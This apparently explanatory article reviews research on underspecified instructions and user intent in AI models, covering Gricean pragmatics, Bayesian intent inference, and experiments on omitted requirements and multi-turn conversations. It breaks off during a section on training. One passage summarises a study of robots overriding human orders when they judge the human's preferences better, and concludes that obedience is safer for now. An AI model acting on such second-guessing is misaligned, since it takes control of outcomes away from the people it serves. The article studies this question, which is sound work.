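# Unstated intent and underspecified instructions in multimodal AI models

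## What users mean, what they say, and what a model receives

Generative AI models turn people's instructions into text, pictures, sound, video and actions on a computer. People usually type or say only a sentence or two and leave the model to supply the rest, and the result doesn't always suit them. Philosophers of language, psychologists, interface designers and AI alignment researchers have all worked on this mismatch between what people mean and what they say, mostly under different names.

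*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) uses the request "Write a toast for Taylor" as an example. The request leaves out who Taylor is, the occasion, the speaker's relation to Taylor, the length and the tone. The paper also gives a fuller version, in which Taylor is the speaker's best friend, the party is for Taylor's retirement, and the toast should run about five minutes, warm the room, include a joke and mention golf. This version still leaves out who else will be there, whether Taylor minds jokes about age, and whether the model should write a script to read aloud or notes to speak from. No one would think to add that the toast should be in a language the guests understand.

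### What can be missing

A user's *intent* is what they want from the output, including the parts they have not said and may not yet have decided. The *input* is everything the model receives, whether text, audio, images, video or other signals. A *channel* is any route by which evidence of the intent reaches the model, such as words, tone of voice, a drawing or a pointing finger.

An instruction is *underspecified* when it leaves out something that matters, so that several different outputs comply with it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study of prompts with requirements removed, defines the term in nearly the same way and restricts it to "essential" requirements. The restriction is needed because every instruction omits countless things, most of them harmless.

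An *ambiguous* instruction has words with two or more distinct readings. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives an example from the Marx Brothers: Groucho tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where he should meet him. A *mistaken* instruction may be clear and complete, but following it would still give the user something they don't want, as when someone asks for a wedding toast after mixing up two invitations. People have long hoped that machines could handle such mistakes. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a command on the Symbolics Lisp Machine called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". A programmer could type it after an error to have the computer guess the intended command, and it worked surprisingly often.

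Users leave details out for several reasons, and the reason affects what would help. They may forget to mention that Taylor hates surprises. They may think it is obvious that the party is on Friday and that everyone knows about the golf. They may know what they want but lack the words for it, as people often do with the feel of a picture or the rhythm of a speech. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this by saying "we can know more than we can tell". Or they may not have decided what they want. Someone who has never given a toast may have no view on whether it should end with a joke until they see one that does.

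Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, include a similar division in their taxonomy of interactive AI systems. They call a detail *underexpressed* if the user has a specific answer in mind but has not conveyed it, whether because they forgot, assumed it was understood or could not phrase it. A detail is *indeterminate* if the user has no answer yet but would accept some options and reject others on seeing them, and *underconstrained* if any reasonable choice would do. Asking the user can recover an underexpressed detail, but asking about an underconstrained one wastes their time. If the detail is indeterminate, the user may have no answer to give or may invent one on the spot, so offering a few examples to choose from may work better.

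This "gap" is one of six properties in the taxonomy. The others are how high-level the intent is (an end result, a particular operation, or a physical movement to copy), how directly the user expresses it, who shaped it, how long the system keeps acting on it, and how firmly the user is committed to it. Ram and colleagues applied the scheme to 198 papers from eleven human–computer interaction venues, all on systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. Most of the systems first produced a draft or a set of candidates and waited for a reaction, even when the user already had a clear wish and could have stated it. Almost none distinguished a tentative preference from a firm one.

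The authors acknowledge that they cannot tell from a paper describing a system what its users had in mind. The counts therefore describe what designers assume about users. Two coders also worked together on only about the first quarter of the papers and split the rest.

When the input leaves a detail open, for whatever reason, the model may generate that detail anyway, and the result is called a *default*. Some products use *prompt rewriting*, in which a language model expands the user's prompt before generation starts. The model may also ask the user a *clarifying question* before it generates an output.

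### Why people leave things out

Brevity helps in ordinary conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle: each contributes what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) sets out the four groups of maxims he placed under this principle. The maxims of Quantity call for as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Quality calls for truth, Relation for relevance and Manner for clarity.

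Listeners use these expectations to infer what speakers leave unsaid. Suppose a driver mentions that she is low on gas, and her passenger replies that there is a station around the corner. The remark would be pointless if the station were closed, so she infers that he thinks it is open, though he hasn't said so. Grice called this kind of inference a conversational implicature. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting himself, as the passenger would if he added that he didn't know whether the station was open.

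For someone instructing a machine, the important half of the maxim of Quantity is the rule against saying too much. A person who specified that the toast should be in English, in sentences, and free of insults would sound strange to any human helper. What people leave out is also informative, because someone who wanted the toast in rhyming couplets would normally say so. A request that doesn't mention couplets is therefore some evidence that the person doesn't want them.

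Grice's account applies only to exchanges in which both parties share a goal and know that they do, and some critics find his maxims too loosely defined to explain many actual implicatures. The maxims give a model a reason to look beyond the literal words but little guidance on how far to go.

Clark and Brennan add that speakers rely on *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and know they share. Partners aim for a mutual belief that they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand, and they try to keep their joint effort low. Saying something rough and letting the other person help repair it often takes less effort than planning a flawless sentence. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) measures how much effort common ground saves. Two partners who had to identify abstract figures together used 54 words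 and six turns on one figure the first time, but only 11 words by the third round and four by the sixth.

A stranger given only those last four words would not have understood them. A model at the start of a new chat is in roughly the same position. It has a great deal of public knowledge from its training, but none of what the user and their friends know about Taylor unless the product stores earlier conversations or has access to the user's files.

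Typing makes intent harder to convey. Clark and Brennan observe that people will use more words to reach a goal when they talk than when they type, because speaking takes less effort. In conversation, speakers also get constant evidence of whether they are being understood, such as nods, puzzled looks and questions like "a what?". Someone typing a prompt gets none of this. If the system goes straight to a finished picture, the user won't discover a misunderstanding until they see the result.

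Design researchers approached the problem from the machine's side. Donald Norman described a *gulf of execution* between what a user intends and the actions that a system offers for doing it. In a word processor it is the trouble of finding the right menu. Norman divided interaction into seven stages, beginning with a goal, then an intention, then a sequence of actions, and designers mostly took the intention for granted. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution, since there are no menus to search, and push the difficulty back onto the stage that everyone had skipped. The user now has to foresee what a good result would look like and describe it. They call the distance between the first vague wish and a prompt that would produce a good output the *gulf of envisioning*, and find three gaps in it:

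- The *capability gap* is not knowing how the task should be done. Asking for a one-page summary of two pages is easy, but which points should survive?
- The *instruction gap* is not knowing how to word the request, when a small change of wording can change the output a good deal.
- The *intentionality gap* is not knowing what to expect. A user who never thought about what makes a good toast has little to judge the draft against, and may accept it for want of a reason not to.

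Subramonyam and colleagues argue that trying something and revising it has two drawbacks. Users have to spend time reading each new version, and they fixate on the first one they see, polishing it without ever looking at the quite different toast they might have preferred. The researchers draw on cognitive psychology and a close reading of existing interfaces, so they explain the difficulty but don't measure it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge and reports that users consistently leave prompts underspecified.

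### Trying to do what the user wants

In AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue, the usual definition of *intent alignment* comes from the researcher Paul Christiano. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He was calling this property "intent alignment" by the time of an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

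Christiano's definition of alignment concerns motive. In his example, an assistant buys apples for H because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned, because it was trying to do what H wanted. Knowing H better would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. In Christiano's account, an aligned assistant would also decide whether to ask H about the fruit by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be.

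In experiments on generative models, the same phrase, or a close relative of it, refers to how well an output matches what the user wanted, which is easier to observe. The match can be poor even when a model is trying hard, in whatever sense a model tries, because nobody told it about the oranges, and it can be good because of a lucky default. Christiano calls his own definition extremely imprecise, and finds "what H wants" an even more troublesome phrase than "trying".

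In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalize part of this problem. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from how they behave. In the cooperative version, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward. That reward depends on a parameter θ. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. Everything the human does is evidence about θ, and the robot does best by acting on its current beliefs while it continues to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best joint strategy depends only on the state of the world and the robot's current belief about θ. They also show that the human should often teach, accepting a slightly worse result now to give the robot a clearer signal.

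On this view, an instruction is evidence of a person's goal rather than the goal itself. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that blind obedience is the best policy only if the human never makes mistakes. The paper assumes a human who usually gives good orders but sometimes gives bad ones, with worse orders being less likely. It compares a robot that obeys every order with one that estimates the human's preferences from all the orders so far and acts on that estimate. If the second robot's model of the human is right, it does at least as well as the obedient robot on average in every round, and the two perform equally only if they always act alike.

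The robot's advantage over blind obedience depends on its model of the human. When the model leaves out something the human cares about, the robot disobeys too often, and obedience can be the better policy. Extra, irrelevant features in the model do less harm. They make the robot more obedient, and it still outperforms a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that systems should, for now, err on the side of obedience. Their proofs and simulations mostly concern a simplified game in which each round is independent of the last, so they are better evidence for the general point than for any particular amount of second-guessing.

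Both papers also assume that the human already knows θ. The assumption fits users who forgot to say what they wanted, assumed it was understood or could not explain it, but not users who had not decided, because they have no settled value of θ for the robot to discover.

### Guessing an intent from incomplete input

Suppose for the moment that the user does have a definite intent. Bayes' rule then gives the ideal way to guess it:

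P(intent | input) ∝ P(input | intent) × P(intent)

P(intent) is the *prior*, or how common each intent is before the model sees the input. P(input | intent) is the chance that someone with that intent would produce exactly this input. Multiplying the two for each possible intent, then rescaling the products to add up to one, gives the probability of each intent given the input.

Suppose "Write a toast for Taylor" could mean four things: a warm or funny toast, for a wedding or a retirement. The numbers in this example are invented. Weddings are four times as common as retirements, and people want warm and funny toasts equally often. But people who want a funny toast tend to ask for one, so only 20% of them would send just those five words, compared with 60% of those who want a warm one.

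| Intent | Prior | Chance of the bare request | Product | Probability after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, wedding | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Funny, wedding | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Warm, retirement | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Funny, retirement | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The probability that the user wants a warm toast rises from 50% to 75%, even though the request doesn't mention tone. This illustrates Grice's point that listeners can infer meaning from what a speaker leaves out. A model that must answer immediately should write a warm wedding toast, which will be right 60% of the time.

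Information theory measures the remaining doubt as *entropy*, the sum of −p log₂ p over the possibilities, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. The four intents had 1.72 bits before the request and have 1.53 after it. Now add another channel C, such as the user's voice. For a reasoner who updates perfectly, the average drop in entropy is the *conditional mutual information*:

I(intent; C | text) = H(intent | text) − H(intent | text, C)

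Here H(intent | text) is the average entropy of the intent once the text is known, and H(intent | text, C) is the average entropy once C is also known. A real model cannot, on average, do better than a perfect reasoner, so I(intent; C | text) is the most that the channel can contribute.

Suppose the user speaks the same five words aloud, and that 80% of people who want a funny toast sound playful when they ask, compared with 10% of those who want a warm one. Hearing the voice then reduces the average uncertainty by 0.32 bits, from 1.53 to 1.22, and raises the chance that the best guess is right from 60% to 70%. Even a voice that always revealed the toast's intended tone would remove only 0.81 bits, because the other 0.72 concern the occasion, and in this example people sound the same whatever the occasion. A truthful answer to "Is it a wedding?" would remove those 0.72 bits, more than twice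 what the imperfect voice removes.

The limit holds on average, but uncertainty can rise in a single case. If the user sounds playful, a funny wedding toast becomes the best guess, at 58%, and total uncertainty rises slightly, to 1.57 bits. The playful voice is evidence against the earlier, fairly confident guess, so the new guess is better even though it is less certain.

Three different failures can look identical to a disappointed user. In the first, the intent never reached the model because no channel carried the occasion, so the model could at best guess what was most likely. In the second, the model received the evidence but didn't use it, as when a system gets a playful recording and answers as though it had read only the words. In the third, the model understood the request but didn't satisfy it, as when it correctly settles on a funny wedding toast and then writes one without a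 good joke. Adding channels can help with the first failure but not the second.

Chatbots and image generators have implicit priors about what users want, which they learn in training and which show up as defaults. Researchers have also built systems that explicitly calculate how likely each possible intent is. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes one that helps a person in a simulated world. For each goal the person might have, the system plans how the two of them would reach it together. It then works out how likely the person's observed moves would be under that plan, uses a language model to estimate how likely their words would be, and combines these with a prior that treats all goals as equally likely. If someone puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks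 and knives?", the system infers from the plates that they want three of each.

An easy mistake in this method is to count the assistant's own past moves as evidence of the person's goal. If the assistant had been standing still, it could then infer that the goal needs no help.

On 30 puzzles in which the person wanted one of four gems behind locked doors, the system gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used the person's words and actions together. The figure was 0.55 with words alone and 0.31 with actions alone, not much above the 0.25 of a blind guess. In a household simulator with more possible goals, the figures were 0.63 with both, 0.37 with words alone and 0.25 with actions alone. Using both worked much better than using either alone, so words and actions supplied different information.

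The system also picks the action with the best expected result across all the goals the person might have, rather than acting only on the most likely one. When a person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both of the gems the person might want.

OpenAI's GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, saw the final frame of each gem puzzle along with the instruction, but gave the true goal a probability of only 0.29. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that the puzzles demanded too much spatial reasoning and planning. Models have improved enormously since then, so the result is no guide to current ones, but it is a clear example of a model receiving evidence and making little use of it. Their own method is limited because it has to list every possible goal, which is feasible with four gems but not with all the toasts a user might want.

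### Speech as a transcript and as sound

Some systems first pass a spoken instruction through a speech recogniser, which writes out the words as a *transcript* that a language model then processes like typed text. This discards *prosody*, the pitch, timing and loudness of the speech, and can introduce mistakes. A recogniser that writes "tailor" for "Taylor" usually passes on the wrong word without marking it as uncertain.

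In the other, the model takes in the sound directly. Software cuts the recording into short slices, a neural network called an encoder converts them into lists of numbers, and the model processes these lists together with those that represent text. A model that accepts text, images, audio and video directly in this way is called an *omni-modal model*.

In the toast example, the transcript of the spoken request is the same five words that the user could have typed, so it adds zero bits. Transcription removes the playful voice before the language model receives the request, and the model cannot recover it, no matter how good it is. Direct audio keeps the 0.32 bits available, but the model may still not use them, particularly if its training mostly rewarded getting the words right.

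Clark and Brennan list audibility among the properties that distinguish one medium from another, because people who can hear each other can notice timing and intonation. In one of their examples, a speaker trying to pick out a figure for a partner says that the next one is "the person ice skating that has two arms?" The sentence is a statement, but the rising pitch makes it a request to confirm that the description is good enough. A careful transcript might keep the question mark, but one that uses a full stop instead makes an unsure speaker look certain.

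### Scoring an output against an intent

To study intent alignment, researchers need a record of what the user wanted. This *reference intent* may be a detailed description, a checklist, a target picture or a person's own account. The researchers withhold it from the model, give the model an input that expresses only part of it, and have a judge compare the output with the full record. The judge may be a human rater, often the person who had the intent. Because human ratings are slow and expensive, many studies use a *model judge*, an AI model that scores the output. If the model being tested can ask questions, a *simulated user*, another AI model with access to the reference intent, may answer them.

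Model judges can be accurate on narrow questions. Yang and colleagues had language models check outputs against single requirements, and a sample of the verdicts agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time on average. Whether a text mentions visa rules has a much clearer answer than whether a picture has the mood someone hoped for, so a figure from the first kind of question shouldn't be applied to the second. Simulated users distort results in a different way. They are given the whole intent in writing, so they never forget, lack the words or change their minds. Forgetting and lacking the words are a large part of why real instructions are incomplete.

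A low score can come from any of the three failures, and a good study design separates them by varying the input. If the model fails even when it receives the complete reference intent in plain words, it has trouble satisfying the request. If it succeeds with the full description but fails with the short instruction, the missing details mattered. If researchers supply those details through another channel, such as a recording or a sketch, and the score doesn't change, either the channel didn't convey them or the model didn't use them. Human raters given the same recording or sketch can help determine which.

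A perfect score may also be impossible for anyone. In the gem puzzles, 100 human participants gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, below the system's 0.74, and some puzzles left two or more goals impossible to tell apart. If the highest achievable score were 0.8, for example, 0.74 would be close to the best possible result.

A harder problem is that a reference intent is complete and fixed, while real intents often aren't. If the record has Taylor's toast ending with a joke only because a researcher had to write something there, a toast that ends on a warm note loses a point over a detail the user might never have cared about. The first draft may also change what undecided users want, so scoring it against a record written earlier can penalize an output they would have been delighted with.

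## Text prompts that leave requirements out or supply them late

When a user communicates only by text, a requirement can fail to shape the output because the user never states it or states it after the model has already answered. Two experiments from 2025 cover these cases. Yang and colleagues removed requirements from prompts and checked whether models met them anyway. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues gave models every requirement but spread them over several messages.

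### Sixty requirements, half of them unstated

Yang and colleagues consider developers who build products on language models. Someone chatting with a model can ask again if the answer disappoints, but a developer writes one prompt that has to serve thousands of users. In their example, the prompt for a travel assistant sets the tone and rules out bookings, but doesn't mention visas or weather. A customer who asks for a plan for a week in China in July may get an itinerary with no warning about either.

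The experiment used three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, the researchers collected 20 plausible requirements. About a third came from prompts that companies and developers had published. For the rest, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate candidates based on either possible failures or the actual mistakes of three smaller models, and human annotators picked the ones they thought important. Some requirements, such as opening with a short summary, apply to every output. Others apply only in certain cases, such as giving advice about entry rules when the traveller crosses a border.

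Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements and omitted the rest. The researchers arranged the 20 in a circle and made one prompt from each run of ten neighbours, so each requirement appeared in ten prompts and was missing from the other ten. They then gave 100 test questions per task to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o, and o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

Each requirement had its own *validator* to check the outputs. A few validators were short Python scripts, which were enough for checks such as minimum length. The others were model judges that followed a written plan. For a conditional requirement, the judge first checked whether the requirement applied, and passed the output if it didn't.

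When the prompt left a requirement out, accuracy (the share of outputs that met the requirement) fell by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% at worst. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the models met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the kind of requirement.

| Kind of requirement | Cases in which models almost always met it unstated |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Taken from published prompts | 65.2% |
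| Applies to every output | 53.2% |
| All requirements | 41.1% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |
| Found by studying models' mistakes | 21.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that models do well on format because the same conventions suit nearly every task, so developers build them in during training. A conditional requirement is harder because the model has to detect that this particular customer needs a visa. Judging by the figure for published prompts, their writers spent many of their words asking for things the models would have done anyway.

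The format figure rests on only five requirements. The conditional figure is, if anything, too high, because a model passes automatically whenever the condition doesn't arise. The overall 41.1% depends on the mix of requirements, because those found by studying mistakes were included for being ones that models tended to miss. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with health advice and lesson plans, the rate was only 25.1%. The effect of leaving a requirement out changed less. On those two tasks, models met 83.6% of stated requirements and 59.5% of unstated ones.

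The guesses were also unstable. A model might meet an unstated requirement under one prompt and miss it under another. Accuracy on unstated requirements had a standard deviation of 8.9% across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated ones. Removing requirements that conflict with each other, a possible source of the variation, widened the contrast. The standard deviation was then under 1% for stated requirements and over 7% for unstated ones. A developer who edits one line of a prompt can therefore lose an unrelated behaviour.

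### When the model changes underneath the prompt

A model's default behaviour can change from one version to the next. Yang and colleagues compared three releases of GPT-4o and three of Llama-3-70B, keeping the prompts fixed. Most updates left a behaviour unchanged or improved it, but accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the proportion among stated ones. The August 2024 release of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May release to produce text that a reader could skim.

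In the terms of the toast example, the developer's intent and prompt both stayed the same and only the prior moved. Nothing alerts the developer to this. Yang and colleagues work out how many outputs someone would have to read to catch such a problem. Let *r* be the chance that the requirement applies to an output, *v* the chance that the model then violates it, and *n* the chance that the reader notices. Catching it with probability *s* takes

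N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − r·v·n)

outputs. If a requirement applies to a fifth of the questions, the model violates it half the time and the reader never misses a violation, a 95% chance of finding it means reading 29 outputs. That is for one requirement, after one update, and the reader has to have thought of the requirement in the first place.

### Why stating everything also hurts

Writing every requirement into the prompt only partly solves the problem, because models can meet each requirement less often when there are many. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama.

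Part of the loss comes from conflicts between requirements. Asking for an explanation that a beginner can follow made models less likely to describe error handling, and 11.4% of the pairs of requirements interfered with each other in this way. Other losses occurred without any obvious conflict with the rest of the list. For example, GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples in its explanations of code.

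Long inputs can also make models less reliable. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found that their performance varied significantly with input length, even on simple tasks. But length is unlikely to be the problem here, since the prompts with 19 requirements were only about 300 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or less than a page. The models struggled because they had to satisfy so many requirements at once. Unlike an omitted requirement, a neglected one was in the prompt, but the model either overlooked it or sacrificed it to meet another.

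The developer therefore has to choose which requirements to include in the prompt. Yang and colleagues built an optimizer to make this choice. It looks for the set of stated requirements that gives the highest average accuracy over all the requirements, including the unstated ones. With nineteen requirements, there are 524,288 possible sets. The optimizer tries nine, using a standard technique called Bayesian optimization to choose the next set based on the results so far. It tended to leave out format requirements, which the models mostly met anyway.

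The resulting prompts were 3.8% more accurate on average and 41–45% shorter. A second optimizer, which used the validators' scores as feedback, kept more of the requirements but reworded and reordered them, and gained 5.8%. Yang and colleagues' headline gain of 4.8% is the average of the two. The gain varied by task, with accuracy rising from 83.5% to about 92% on product descriptions but only from 80.3% to about 81% on travel advice. The feedback on individual requirements also turned out not to be essential. On the code task, an existing optimizer without that feedback came within 0.2% of the second one when it could use the same budget for more attempts, though it took nearly three times as long.

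The study did not involve real users. Annotators chose requirements that seemed important for the task, so it measures how well the models' defaults match what a reasonable person might want, not what a particular traveller wanted. The models are also old now, and the penalty for 19 requirements is the number most likely to have shrunk, because developers train models to follow long lists of instructions. However, Yang and colleagues found the same general pattern in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a somewhat newer model. A better model still has to guess at unstated requirements, such as a visa warning, though it can guess more accurately.

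### Complete instructions, one piece at a time

In a chat, users can add requirements they forgot. Laban and colleagues tested whether adding requirements later works as well as stating them at the start.

They took existing test questions with known answers and cut each into pieces, which they call *shards*. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the cut-up version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages supply his opponent (his sister), his speed, the target and the melting, one at a time. Someone who has heard everything except the melting would reasonably answer three hours, but the correct answer is five, because melting reduces Jay's gain to 12 snowballs an hour.

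GPT-4o proposed the cuts, and the researchers reviewed each set by hand. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. If the model under test asked how fast Jay works, for example, GPT-4o-mini gave the speed next. The model under test wasn't told that more information was coming, and the conversation ended when it gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out.

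Each question appeared in three forms: the original text, its pieces as a bullet list in a single message, and the same pieces spread over a conversation. The bullet list is the important control because it has the same wording and information as the conversation. If a model does well on the list but badly in the conversation, splitting up the question did not remove anything the model needed.

Laban and colleagues ran 600 instructions from six tasks through 15 models, ten times in each form, for more than 200,000 conversations. These are the average scores out of 100 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models they tested:

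| Task | Original text | Bullet list | Spread over a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Writing database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calling software functions | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School maths | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Captioning a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarising documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models, scores were 39% lower in conversation than with the original text, while models given the bullet list kept 95.1% of their original performance. Strong models lost about as large a share of their scores in conversation as weak ones. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were a third longer.

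The scoring favoured the conversations. In the conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Laban and colleagues point out that a model got credit for its best answer on any turn, so it had several chances in a conversation but only one when given a single message.

Supplying a prompt in pieces doesn't hurt every task. GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's performance dropped little when they received a German document for translation two sentences at a time. New sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones, whereas a late fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

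### Best case and unreliability

An average score of 60 can describe a model that always solves the same six problems in ten, or one that solves almost any problem in some runs and fails it in others. Laban and colleagues used the ten repeated runs of each instruction to distinguish these cases. A model's *aptitude* on an instruction is the 90th percentile of its ten scores, or roughly its best case. Its *unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one. They averaged both measures over all the instructions.

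The paper's example uses ten instructions. A model that always solves six of them and never solves the other four has an average of 60, an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of zero. A model that solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten, and never solves the last one, also has an average of 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

Moving from the original text to a conversation lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction ended up about 50 points apart. Laban and colleagues conclude that models can mostly still solve the problem, but no longer dependably.

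The scoring method exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because four of the six tasks mark an answer as either right or wrong. On those tasks, a model that solves a problem in two to eight of its ten runs gets 100 for aptitude and 100 for unreliability. Its success rate could fall from 80% to 20% without changing either score, and a fall from 100% to 50% would appear only as lost reliability. The finding that a good run remains possible is sound, but it is weaker evidence of how often one happens.

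Reducing the randomness in models' word choice helped little in conversations. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to 2.8 with the original text but stayed around 30 in conversation, where a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the exchange. Splitting instructions into fewer pieces didn't help much either. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, using just two messages already caused much of the harm. The conference version adds that this test used only instructions long enough to split into eight pieces, so it may overstate the harm to simpler requests.

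### Newer models on the same test

Laban and colleagues published their code, and their paper won a best-paper award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page. Several groups have since run the same test on later models.

Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. The largest improvement was in Python, where some models lost only 10–20%.

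*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026), a larger follow-up, tested five models and measured how many points out of 100 each one's score fell from the complete instruction to the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, xAI's Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and the small open model Qwen3-14B 22.4. Grok scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest gap.

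The 13.7 figure isn't directly comparable with the original 39%, because the first is in points and the second is a proportion. Li and colleagues also ran each conversation only once, at the lowest randomness setting, and scored only the final answer. GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, has an average gap of about 28 points in the original study and 19 in the new one, so the change of method accounts for a good part of the difference. Within the new study, Luna's gap is about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's, which is progress, but slow compared with how much models improved at almost everything else over the same period.

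### Why early guesses persist

By the last turn, the model has all the information that was in the bullet list. An ideal Bayesian reasoner should end with the same beliefs regardless of the order in which evidence arrives. The main difference for the model is that the conversation also contains its own earlier replies.

Laban and colleagues found several signs that these replies do harm. On code and maths, conversations in which the model first tried a full answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the final fifth. (On the other four tasks, models nearly always answered straight away.) This is only a correlation, and a model may wait longer in conversations that were going well anyway. Each attempt also tended to build on the last, and final answers were 20–300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even the correct Python programs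 were 27% longer, possibly because the model patched its first guess without removing the assumptions in it.

When the researchers added a final message that told GPT-4o its earlier solutions were wrong and listed all the pieces again, its score on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when it saw the same list with no conversation before it. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn helped less, raising the score to 65.3, and warning the model in advance that the user might reveal things gradually gained about 1%. The researchers therefore advise users to ask the model to collect everything said so far into one instruction, then to paste that instruction into a new chat.

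Li and colleagues directly tested the effect of the model's earlier replies. In finished conversations, they replaced each of those replies with the single word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its last answer again. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this corrected 50.9% of the wrong answers but made 14.7% of the right ones wrong. Filler of the same length as the original replies had nearly the same effect, so the gain didn't come from shortening the conversation.

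However, the average score over 2,973 conversations rose by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average gap. Deleting replies raised scores by 22.3 points when the task was to call software functions but lowered them by 13.3 when it was to write code, presumably because a draft program contains useful work as well as bad assumptions. Some of the reversals were also noise. When the researchers repeated 60 of their strongest single-reply replacements, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs. A model's own replies are therefore one cause of the gap, and the decisive one in some conversations, but much of it must come from the difficulty of combining facts that arrive separately.

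Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that a model is sensible to answer an incomplete request by guessing what a typical user would mean, because developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies. They place the fault in how the model interprets the user's next message. The simulated user never objects to a wrong answer and just states the next fact. People usually take carrying on without complaint as acceptance, and a model that does the same will treat its guess as settled. One guideline that their system extracted from failed conversations was to assume that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it.

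That explains part of the effect, and it suggests that the benchmark's user behaves unlike a real one, who would probably say "no, they melt". Liu and colleagues go further and claim that larger models can't close the gap because the missing information isn't in the conversation. This is true of the early turns, but it can't explain failure on the last turn, when the conversation contains all the information and the same model succeeds with the bullet list.

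The two experiments show different stages of the same mechanism, in which a model fills in the user's intent with defaults it learned in training until something contradicts them. In the prompts that Yang and colleagues tested, nothing contradicted the default, so it decided the outcome, whether that helped or hurt. In the conversations, a contradiction did arrive, but the model had already given an answer based on its default, and that answer had become part of its input. A model that relies on that answer treats its own guess that nothing melts as something Jay's friend said. The robot assistant makes much the same mistake when it counts its own past moves as evidence of what the person wants.

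### Training models to wait

If the problem comes from habits learned in training, different training should reduce it. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) tested this on five small open models.

The first stage trained each model on conversations where the right response to an incomplete question is to hold off or ask for the missing detail. In the second stage, one copy of the model, the teacher, received the bullet list, while another copy, the student, went through the conversation and wrote its own replies. At the final answer, when both had the same information, the training compared the probabilities each copy gave to every possible next token and moved the student's closer to the teacher's.

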